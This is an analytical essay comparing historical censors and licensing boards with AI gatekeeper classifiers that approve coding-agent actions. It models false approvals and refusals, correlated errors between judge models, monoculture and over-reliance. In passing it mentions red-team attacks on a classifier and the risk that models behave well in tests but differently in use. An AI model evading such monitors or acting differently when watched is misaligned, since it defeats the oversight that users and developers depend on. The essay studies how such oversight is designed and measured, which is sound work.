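The Jewish Press (2021) reports that by the eighteenth century hardly any Jewish religious book appeared without a haskama, a rabbi's letter of approval. Yosef Shaul Nathanson wrote over 300, while the Vilna Gaon, the most famous Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century, wrote three. These totals can't show which man was stricter, because they leave out the requests each refused. But some rabbis complained that the letters had come to be used for flattery.

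When many rabbis can approve a book, one refusal doesn't block it, and readers can judge an approval by who signed it. But an author can look for the most obliging rabbi, who, unlike a Catholic bishop, may never hear about an earlier refusal.

### English press licensing

The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before printing in England. A printer had to enter a book with the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, and obtain a licence from the official responsible for its subject. The text of the Act on British History Online divides the work as follows:

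| Subject | Licenser |
|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor, among others |
| History and affairs of state | A Secretary of State |
| Heraldry | The Earl Marshal or the Kings of Arms |
| All other books | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |

The university chancellors had their own licensing powers. Parliament took most of this scheme from a 1637 decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court. British History Online's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* lists medicine, philosophy and poetry in the last category. Medical books therefore went to churchmen, although law books went to people who knew the law.

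A licenser approved a single written copy, which the printer had to return to an official registry after printing the book. An official could then compare the printed book with the approved text. Without this check, a printer could easily have shown the licenser one text and printed another.

*Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how enforcement moved from the guild towards the government. Under the earlier decrees, only the guild's officers had searched for illegal books. The Act let royal messengers search as well, with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State. Responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books passed to the Surveyor of the Press, a post Roger L'Estrange held from August 1663. He also licensed books outside the main categories, because the Act had left it unclear who should. L'Estrange was therefore both a gatekeeper and a monitor, as Claude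 Code's classifier is today.

Parliament first passed the Act for only two years. It renewed the Act several times, let it lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685 and let it expire for good in 1695. A committee of the House of Commons argued that licensing had failed to achieve its purpose, and that the courts could punish writers of treasonable books after publication. Most of the committee's other objections concerned restraints on trade and the guild's monopolies. Deazley finds little in them about freedom of speech.

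### Licensing people instead of products

A professional licensing board approves a person once, after training and examinations, instead of approving each piece of their work. A licensed doctor can then treat thousands of patients without asking the board to approve each prescription. The licence works like a standing permission in a coding agent. It saves a great deal of reviewing, but the board can't stop an individual mistake before it happens.

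A licence can limit what its holder may do. In the early twentieth century, several American states barred licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. In the terms used for AI gates, midwives in those two states had a standing permission for normal births and a duty to escalate the rest.

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from these midwife laws. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the period from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states required midwives to hold a licence. Most women then gave birth at home, where a single doctor or midwife was responsible for them. It was therefore easier than it would be in a modern hospital to connect one group's licensing with its patients' deaths. In simplified form, the researchers estimated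 this equation:

ln(*M*) = *β* × *L* + state effect + year effect + other controls

*M* is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year. *L* is 1 if the state required midwives to hold a licence that year, and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The estimate of *β* therefore reflects how the death rate changed when a state adopted a licensing law, compared with changes in other states over the same years.

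In the main analyses, licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 7 to 8 percent. Another version of the analysis estimated the reduction at about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648. Midwives attended roughly 40 percent of births before the First World War. If the whole benefit went to their patients, deaths among those women fell by about 18 percent.

States that licensed midwives may also have been improving public health in other ways. To check, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths that midwives could not have affected, including deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth. Neither fell significantly when states adopted the laws. Maternal deaths also had not started falling faster in those states beforehand. The evidence for a real effect is good, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3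 to 12 percent for the estimate with the fullest controls.

Even light requirements seem to have helped. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Such laws reduced deaths by about 5 percent. The estimated effect was larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect was also larger in towns, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly. The number of professional midwives didn't fall, though no figures exist for the untrained women who also attended births.

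Tightening an existing regime may achieve much less than introducing one. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study of dental licensing, which found that air force recruits from the strictest states had no better teeth than other recruits. There was evidence, however, that strict licensing had raised the price of basic dental work.

### What licensing costs

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the costs and benefits of licensing for workers and consumers. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing had these effects:

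- Wages rose by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent.
- Employment in the occupation fell by 29 percent.
- The total value that workers and consumers gained from the occupation fell by about 12 percent.

Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss, mainly because higher wages made up for only 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Consumers bore the other 30 percent because the higher value they placed on the service offset only 80 percent of the price increase.

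These results are compatible with the midwife study. The 12 percent loss is an average for occupations that states disagree about licensing, where the benefit of licensing is most doubtful. It doesn't apply to doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to such occupations, they found that licensing probably leaves people better off. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by hit by falling masonry.

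The drawbacks of licensing apply only partly to AI. Licensing is burdensome mainly because people spend years qualifying, which an overseen model doesn't have to do before each command. An AI gate's drawbacks are computing use, delay and false refusals. The benefits that Kleiner and Soltas leave out also matter more for AI, because an agent that deletes a shared branch harms colleagues who never agreed to use it. In both licensing and AI, approval is most useful where mistakes are serious and people can't easily judge quality themselves, so a gate is easier to justify for changes to a production database than for spelling corrections.

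### The argument from history

People who expect AI gates to repeat the failures of older approvers can argue as follows:

1. Older approval regimes failed because approvers had bad incentives and more work than they could do well.
2. Gatekeeper models face similar incentives and limits.
3. So gatekeeper models will probably fail in similar ways.

The conclusion is plausible, but both premises need qualifying.

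### Why did the older regimes fail?

The historical record exaggerates how often approvers failed. An author whose book a censor wrongly refuses may complain for years, and historians may take up the story. When a censor catches a mistake, the author corrects it and everyone forgets. Suppose a censor makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. If historians write about ten of the mistakes and five of the correct decisions, two-thirds of the recorded decisions are failures, although the censor's error rate is 2 percent.

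Licensing has the same problem. No woman in 1925 could have known that she survived childbirth because her state had licensed her midwife. Researchers found the benefit only by comparing death rates across states and decades. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the imprimatur or the Act of 1662.

The record can also make approvers look better than they were, because it omits books that were never written. Some authors expected a refusal and didn't try. Historical cases are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and how, but poor evidence of how often it does.

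Bad incentives and limited capacity explain capture and bottlenecks well, but they don't explain every failure. A conscientious censor with plenty of time can still enforce an outdated rule, as happened in Rome in 1820, when a censor held up Giuseppe Settele's astronomy textbook because it treated the earth's motion as fact. Some printers never applied for a licence, however good the licensers were.

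In each of the four failures, a gate falls short of its own purpose, whether or not that purpose is good. A licenser who suppressed criticism of the king was doing what the government wanted, so the gate had not failed in this sense, however much a modern reader may object to its purpose. The Commons committee thought that press licensing hadn't worked, but it was arguing for ending the Act, and most of its complaints were about trade.

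### Do AI gates face the same pressures?

A gatekeeper model has no career to advance or protect, and it gains nothing from flattering an author, so several familiar reasons for bias in human approvers don't apply to it.

But the company that runs the model has its own interests, and it chooses the model's training, instructions and threshold. Its interests may even be the opposite of a censor's. A licenser had reason to be too strict, because he could expect trouble from the government if he approved a seditious book, while few people in power would have minded if he refused a harmless one. The company has reason to make its gate too lenient, because users of a coding agent notice every needless refusal at once but may never learn about a dangerous action that happened to do no damage. If AI gates do develop a bias, the censors' record may be a misleading guide to its direction.

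Models also differ from human censors in capacity. John Milton argued in 1644 that anyone able enough to license books would soon weary of the work. A model doesn't tire, and a company can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for. Money still limits review, so Anthropic uses a quick filter and reserves careful reasoning for the actions the filter flags. Lack of information is a tighter limit. A diocesan censor may spend two months on a book and can read all of it, but Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, and running it for longer won't reveal which of two similar jobs the user meant.

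The biggest difference is that developers can test a model on planted cases. L'Estrange would have noticed if someone had handed him the same manuscript 50 times with one detail changed each time. Ji and colleagues ran a very similar test on auto mode with their ambiguous tasks. Such tests can expose a weakness before it does any harm, whereas older regimes usually learned of their mistakes from complaints. This advantage depends on choosing the right cases, since Ji and colleagues measured a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had.

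Another objection is that censors guarded belief, while AI gates mostly guard against damage. Mistakes are easier to identify when people agree on the standard, and people who disagree about theology can still agree that an agent deleted the wrong branch. But the objection has little force against professional licensing, which also exists to prevent damage. It is also weaker for gates on text, such as the classifiers that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because they control what people can read. Even a gate on actions often has to interpret a user's vague sentence, which is closer to a censor's work than to measuring damage.

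Finally, fewer safeguards remain if an AI gate is removed. The Commons could abandon licensing partly because the courts could still punish authors after publication. Nobody can usefully punish a coding agent. A court could hold its developer liable, but that wouldn't restore files the agent had deleted. AI gates may therefore be worth keeping even if they make mistakes that would have justified abolishing a press licenser.

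| | Older approvers | Gatekeeper models |
|---|---|---|
| What they approve | A book or a person | One action or answer |
| Source of bias | The approver's career, loyalties and fears | Training, and the company's commercial interests |
| Limit on good review | Time and fatigue | Computing cost and missing context |
| How mistakes come to light | Mostly complaints and later harm | Planted cases, as well as complaints and later harm |
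| Response to a refusal | Revise, appeal or try another approver | Try another command or ask the user |
| Remedy for a wrong approval | Withdraw the permission or licence | Often none once the command has run |

Because of these differences, the argument from history supports only a weaker conclusion. The older regimes show several ways an approver can fail, and AI gates share enough of the underlying conditions that developers should test for each one. Only measurements of the AI gates themselves can show how often they will fail.

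### Approving a model and approving an action

Some policymakers want a government agency to approve advanced AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether this would work. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that advanced AI fits such a regime badly in four respects:

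- **Defining the product.** Developers and users can alter a model by training it further or building it into new software, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product that needs new approval.
- **Measuring the risk.** Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Advanced AI may cause harms to which nobody can assign a probability, or which nobody has yet imagined.
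- **Seeing what firms do.** AI developers are reluctant to share information and often document their tests poorly. A regulator might miss a bad test result, or an entire model.
- **Enforcing a refusal.** A developer could train a model without reporting it, or move to a country with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks. They don't think these obstacles are permanent, and point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop.

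Their paper is about approving whole models. Gates on individual outputs avoid some of these problems. A coding agent's commands pass through the company's own software, which can record them and hold them back. Most of the harms are also familiar, such as deleted files and leaked passwords. But standing permissions let many actions through without review. The gate also covers only the product it is built into, and a user can always switch to another agent.

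Risk is easier to measure for outputs than for models, because developers can collect thousands of similar commands, whereas a regulator would have only a handful of advanced models to compare. Measuring it is still difficult, because dangerous commands are rare and people who write synthetic ones tend to cover dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If a gatekeeper model learned to do this, planted cases would give false reassurance.

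Defining what the gate has approved can be harder for a command than for a book. A book stays the same between the censor's desk and the printing press, but a command with the same wording can have a different effect by the time it runs. A command to delete every branch whose name begins with "test" could be harmless when the gate approves it and destructive a minute later, if a colleague has just created a branch with a matching name.

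The gate itself also changes. Under canon law, an imprimatur doesn't carry over to a new edition, and developers likewise shouldn't carry a gate's error rates over to a new version. Anthropic has changed both the classifier's underlying model and its rules about consent since March, so the miss rate it measured then applies to an earlier version.

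## One approver or several: how errors add up

The share of a gate's refusals that are right depends on its error rates and on how many of the actions it reviews are dangerous. Suppose a coding agent submits 100,000 actions to a gatekeeper model, and 100 of them are dangerous. The gate has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, so it wrongly approves 17 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of harmless ones. It stops 83 of the dangerous actions and approves 17. It also refuses about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of its roughly 483 refusals, 83 are right, or about one in six.

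The danger rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the false-approval rate and *f* the false-refusal rate, then

share of refusals that are right = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

Only 2 percent of the refusals would be right if ten of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, and 68 percent would be right if 1,000 were. So a user who sees five needless refusals for every useful one can't conclude that the gate is bad, since it has still cut the number of dangerous actions that run from 100 to 17. Its approvals are just as easy to misread. About 99.98 percent of the actions it approves are harmless, but 99.9 percent of all the actions were harmless before review.

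### Vetoes, second chances and votes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways an organisation can combine the decisions of reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one of them does. Compared with a single reviewer, a hierarchy approves fewer bad projects, because they have to get past everyone, but it rejects more good ones, because anyone can stop them. A polyarchy rejects fewer good projects but approves more bad ones.

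Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of *n* members in which at least *k* must approve. If each member approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, and members err independently, the committee approves it with probability

*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For a dangerous action, *p* is the gate's false-approval rate of 0.17. For a harmless one, it is 0.996. Applied to the 100,000 actions, the formula gives:

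| Arrangement | Dangerous actions approved, of 100 | Harmless actions refused, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 17 | 400 |
| Two gates, both must approve | 2.9 | 798 |
| Two gates, either may approve | 31 | 1.6 |
| Three gates, two must approve | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Requiring two gates to both approve cuts false approvals from 17 to 2.9 percent but raises false refusals from 0.4 to about 0.8 percent. A vote among three gates reduces both errors. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviewing cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions by continuing to add reviewers.

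The two structures require very different amounts of reviewing. In the example, the second gate in a hierarchy has to read the 99,517 actions that the first approved, while in a polyarchy it reads only the 483 that the first refused. Claude Code's two-stage classifier is a polyarchy, since either stage can clear an action. Anthropic's measurements imply that the slower second stage cleared about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, and about 11 percent of the dangerous ones. A polyarchy can remove needless refusals with little extra reviewing, but it cannot reduce false approvals.

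In the example, a second veto stops 14 more dangerous actions and refuses 398 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the extra reviewing, it is worth having if a dangerous action does more than about 28 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Deleting a production database is easily that harmful, but deleting a scratch file probably isn't.

Sah and Stiglitz also say that a committee should require more than a bare majority if its members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and if unscreened projects lose money on average. The gate in the example meets the first condition, since it approves 17 percent of dangerous actions and rejects 0.4 percent of harmless ones. It meets the second only if a dangerous action does about 1,000 times as much harm as a harmless action does good, because harmless actions are so much more common.

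### When gates make the same mistakes

All the figures for several gates rest on the strong assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one gate doesn't make a mistake by another on the same action more likely. If both gates wrongly treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the second adds no protection against the first one's mistake.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two gates' false-approval rates, and *r* the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent. A correlation of 1 means that the gates err on exactly the same cases. The probability that both approve a dangerous action is then

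*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. For two gates that each miss 17 percent, chance gives 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9 percent. With *r* = 0.36, the second term adds 0.36 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 5.1 percent. Together the gates miss about 8 percent instead of 2.9 percent. With *r* = 1 they miss 17 percent, the same as one gate.

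Correlation also reduces the extra false refusals, since the gates then tend to refuse the same harmless actions. If *r* is 0.36 for both kinds of error, the second veto stops nine more dangerous actions instead of 14, and refuses 255 more harmless ones instead of 398. That is still about 28 extra false refusals for each extra dangerous action stopped, because correlation reduces both in the same proportion. But the operator still pays for a second review of nearly 100,000 actions, which now stops about a third fewer dangerous ones.

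### How correlated are models' errors?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report the value of 0.36 in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. In their main comparison, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

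Choosing a gate from another company is the obvious way to get an independent opinion, but only about half of the overlap came from correlation. The rest was the overlap that chance produces when both models err fairly often, which switching families doesn't change. In the running example, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from 8.0 to 6.6 percent. Halving both gates' miss rates, with *r* still at 0.36, would reduce them to 3.5 percent. If a gate from another family missed 25 percent of dangerous actions, the pair would miss 8.5 percent, more than the original pair, despite the lower correlation.

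These correlations come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Gorbett and colleagues also tested the verdicts that models gave as text, adjusted so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The correlation was similar, at 0.25, but pairs of models accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.1 percent for pairs of probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not more independent. Neither test involved an agent's commands, so 0.36 is a plausible but unmeasured value for two gates.

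Larger panels run into the same trouble. In May 2026, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as the panel:

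effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. Adding judges hardly helps, because the first five already give 1.96 and the result can never exceed 1/*r*, about 2.6 here.

The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel of nine on the main set of sentences (71.8 percent against 72.0) and better on another set (84.2 against 77.7). Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

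Most other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote missed some of these answers because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) is an exception. Its panel of 21 judges, which checked labels for e-commerce, outperformed every individual judge even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. This can happen when no judge is much better than the others.

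With more than two gates, even accurate pairwise correlations don't determine how many dangerous actions get past all of them. Suppose three gates each miss 17 of the 100 dangerous actions, each pair has eight misses in common, and any gate can block an action. The pairwise correlations are the same whether all three gates miss the same eight actions or each pair shares a different eight, but eight actions get through in the first case and none in the second.

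*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail on the same problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but the gap means that when several approvers can each veto an output, it is safer to count the cases they all miss than to estimate that number from pairs.

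### Do better models fail more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether errors become more similar as models improve. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers had to remove that effect. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

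Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with capability on both benchmarks. They also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. They warned that people may come to rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers share more blind spots.

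A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. The study found two such models, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026) is the main challenge to these findings. It argues that models may seem correlated simply because some questions are hard for all of them. When its baseline allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Kohli also allowed for difficulty but found that it explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of sentences, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale. The two results are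 compatible because they define difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, while the 2026 paper estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that people find easy but models find hard counts as difficult.

When several approvers miss the same dangerous action, the damage is the same whatever the cause. An action that is hard for every model to judge gets past all of them, whether or not their errors count as statistically correlated. But the remedy depends on the cause. A differently trained model may help if the approvers all learned the same bad habit, while a better model or more information is more promising if the case is hard.

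The evidence therefore supports the trend with capability fairly well for benchmark results, but much less well for models in general. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend, but they didn't establish what did. The models they tested are also old now. The more recent models Chen tested still had substantially correlated errors, and the provider mattered little. On a mix of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder test, it was 0.40 and 0.38.

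### The case for one good approver

If a second gate repeats many of the first one's mistakes, an operator may do better to spend the money on improving the first. The test that Anthropic ran with 1,053 human testers supports this. Anthropic swapped one permission request in each tester's coding session for a plainly dangerous command, and compared the tester's decision with auto mode's:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
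|---|---|---|
| Auto mode refused | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 of the commands. Requiring a person's approval as well would have cut that to 110. People and auto mode erred almost independently, with a correlation of only about 0.09 by the formula above, but the second approval added little because people caught only 13.6 percent of the commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, but any reviewer who approves nearly everything would add similarly little.

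The panel studies support using a single approver less strongly than they appear to. Their panels voted, so several weaker judges could outvote the best one. If any approver can veto an output, nothing passes unless the best approver also accepts it, so adding approvers can cause more false refusals but not more false approvals. Kohli also identified the best judge by checking every judge against the correct answers. Operators who don't yet know which approver is best might reasonably use two.

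They should also compare adding a second gate with making the first one stricter. Claude Code's fast filter is roughly equivalent to a stricter gate. Used alone, it missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's March test but refused 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, or about 8,500 in the running example. Two complete gates with a correlation of 0.36 would miss 8 percent and refuse only about 650 harmless actions. On these numbers, a second gate is a much better choice. At a correlation of 0.8, however, the pair would miss 14 percent, and most of the second gate's advantage would be lost.

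The correlation could well be that high if both gates receive the same incomplete information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information given to three judge models, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one example, an assistant that had been given three passages told a user that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer flagged no error in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it identified a price range in one of them. On a benchmark of such cases, where guessing would score 0.5, the judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, so even the cheapest judge did better with the source than any judge did without it.

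Auto mode's classifier has this kind of gap because Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands to protect the classifier from hostile text. A second model with the same view would be no better at telling two similar jobs apart, and letting one gate look up a job's owner would help more than using five gates that can't. A second gate might therefore be most useful if it has a different view. One gate would see the results, the other wouldn't, and both would have to approve. Their errors would probably overlap less than those of two models from different companies that read the same transcript.

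An operator normally needs cases with known answers to measure how often two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by giving both models a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share at least one mistake, and the operator can tell this without knowing which claim is true. An operator could likewise ask two gates whether the user had authorised a deletion, and in a separate query whether the user had not. The check misses consistent errors, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so it gives only a minimum for shared errors, and a low score doesn't prove that the gates err independently.

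### One gate in every session

In practice, everyone who uses the product shares the same approver. In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, as well as in Claude Code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a concern, formalised by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in 2021, that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. This is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop.

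Suppose the same dangerous command comes up in 1,000 sessions. If each session had its own gate, and each gate independently erred 17 percent of the time, about 170 would approve the command, almost always between 135 and 205. If all the sessions share one gate that treats the command identically each time, there is an 83 percent chance that it blocks the command in every session and a 17 percent chance that it approves it in every session. The average is 170 approvals in both cases, but only the shared gate has a realistic chance of failing in every session. Real sessions are less uniform, because users phrase their requests differently and the gate reads their messages. But a systematic mistake, such as treating "clean up" as permission to delete, would still recur wherever people use that phrase.

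Human censors were less uniform. The English Act of 1662 divided books among several licensers, and a Catholic author whose bishop refuses can still apply to another eligible bishop, so one censor's blind spot didn't affect every book in the country. The people who labelled sentences in Kohli's data also look more independent than the models, with panels of ten worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But that estimate assumes people are interchangeable, so it doesn't account for groups who share a habit. Censors trained in one doctrine may also have been far more alike than these labellers.

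Uniformity has advantages too. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research's attacks, it could give every user the improvement, whereas a bishop who learned from a mistake corrected only one diocese. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that, on informational grounds, many algorithms are better than one, provided that the one is only on a par with each of the others. If one gate is much better than its rivals, its users may be safer with it even though they all share its mistakes. But leaving the choice to users can go wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how a shared system can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave everyone worse off, because nobody accounts for the harm of failing at the same time as everyone else.

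A good shared gate is fine for ordinary mistakes that each delete one person's files, because average performance matters most there. If someone could repeat an attack across thousands of companies, the worst case matters more, and a second gate built on a different design is worth adding even if it rarely changes a decision.

### How reliance can cancel the benefit

So far the number of dangerous actions has stayed at 100. But once people have a gate, they may give vaguer instructions, stop reading the agent's plans, or let it use systems they would previously have kept it away from. If the agent then proposes more dangerous actions, some of the gate's benefit disappears.

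The break-even point is easy to calculate. A gate with a false-approval rate of *m* lets through *m* × *D* dangerous actions out of *D* proposed. If people previously had no gate and the agent proposed *D*₀, the gate is worth nothing once

*D* / *D*₀ = 1 / *m*

For *m* = 0.17 this is 5.9. In the running example, if dangerous proposals rise about sixfold, from 100 to 588, the gate approves 100 of them, as many as ran when there was no gate. Any larger rise leaves users worse off than they were without the gate. At the 81 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, a rise of only 23 percent would cancel the gate's benefit. If two gates jointly missed 8 percent, dangerous proposals would have to rise more than twelvefold to cancel it.

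If the gate replaces a person who missed a share *h* of dangerous actions, the break-even rise in dangerous proposals is *h*/*m*, where *m* is the share the gate misses. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86 percent and auto mode missed 11 percent of the same commands, so dangerous proposals would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the gain. But a gate that misses 17 percent is worse from the start than a careful reviewer who missed only 10 percent. Anthropic accepts this and calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Few people seem to review that carefully, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in the mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

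Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests. If dangerous proposals rose by the same proportion, rather than sixfold, about 21 would get through instead of 17, still far below 100. A rise that comes from extra work is also easier to accept than one that comes from carelessness, because people benefit from the work. Some customers, however, have increased their work by well over 25 percent. Nuro, for example, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews the results in the morning.

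Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is mildly reassuring, but users chose their own mode, and careful users may have chosen differently from careless ones. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show whether auto mode led to more sessions being flagged. To detect over-reliance, a company would have to track how many dangerous actions its agents propose per user as well as the share that the gate stops, because the number that get past the gate can rise even if its miss rate stays at 17 percent.

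## Capture: when the approver serves another interest

Adding a second gate or using a better model reduces ordinary mistakes but does little against capture, a lasting bias towards the wrong interest, because two gates with the same owner can share the same bias.

Suppose a factory needs an inspector's certificate that its smoke stays within the legal limit, and the inspector wrongly issues one. In a case of capture, the inspector has learned that factories rehire lenient inspectors, and now gives nearly everyone the benefit of the doubt. This requires no secret payment or lie, and the inspector may sincerely believe that the readings are fair. The same certificate could also result from honest error, if the inspector misread the meter, from bribery, if the factory paid for it, or from deception, if the inspector measured correctly but the factory had switched on its filters just for the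 visit.

One wrong certificate isn't enough to tell whether an inspector is captured or just clumsy. Over many certificates, an honest but clumsy inspector would fail some clean factories and pass some dirty ones, while a captured inspector's mistakes would nearly all favour the factories. Even that pattern isn't proof of capture, because a meter that reads low would produce it too. It would be better evidence if the same inspector reported differently when someone else was paying.

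Capture can also happen without money. A licensing board may consist of people who compete with the applicants, and a regulator may know only what the industry tells it. People with the same training may also find the same things reasonable without any pressure. Capture can make an approver too strict as well as too lenient, since a board of practitioners has reason to be hard on newcomers and easy on its own members.

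### Stigler's theory and its critics

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries normally capture their regulators. Firms want things that only a government can give them, such as barriers against newcomers, and they usually get them because they care more than anyone else. If a rule takes two dollars a year from each of a million customers and gives 100 firms $20,000 each, every firm has a reason to lobby for it, but few customers have a reason even to find out about it. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938.

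That board's later history is hard to reconcile with the theory. In 1978 Congress ended most airline regulation over the objections of most large airlines, and the board later closed. Many environmental and safety rules also cost industries a great deal. Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976 to allow for such defeats for industry. In his version, regulators weigh support from firms against support from consumers.

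Inferring capture from who benefits is also risky. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss wanted evidence that an industry had actually pushed a regulator away from the public interest, which seems the right standard. Laws that shielded licensed midwives from unlicensed rivals also seem to have saved mothers' lives, so a benefit to the licensed group is weak evidence of capture on its own.

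### A guild that guarded the press

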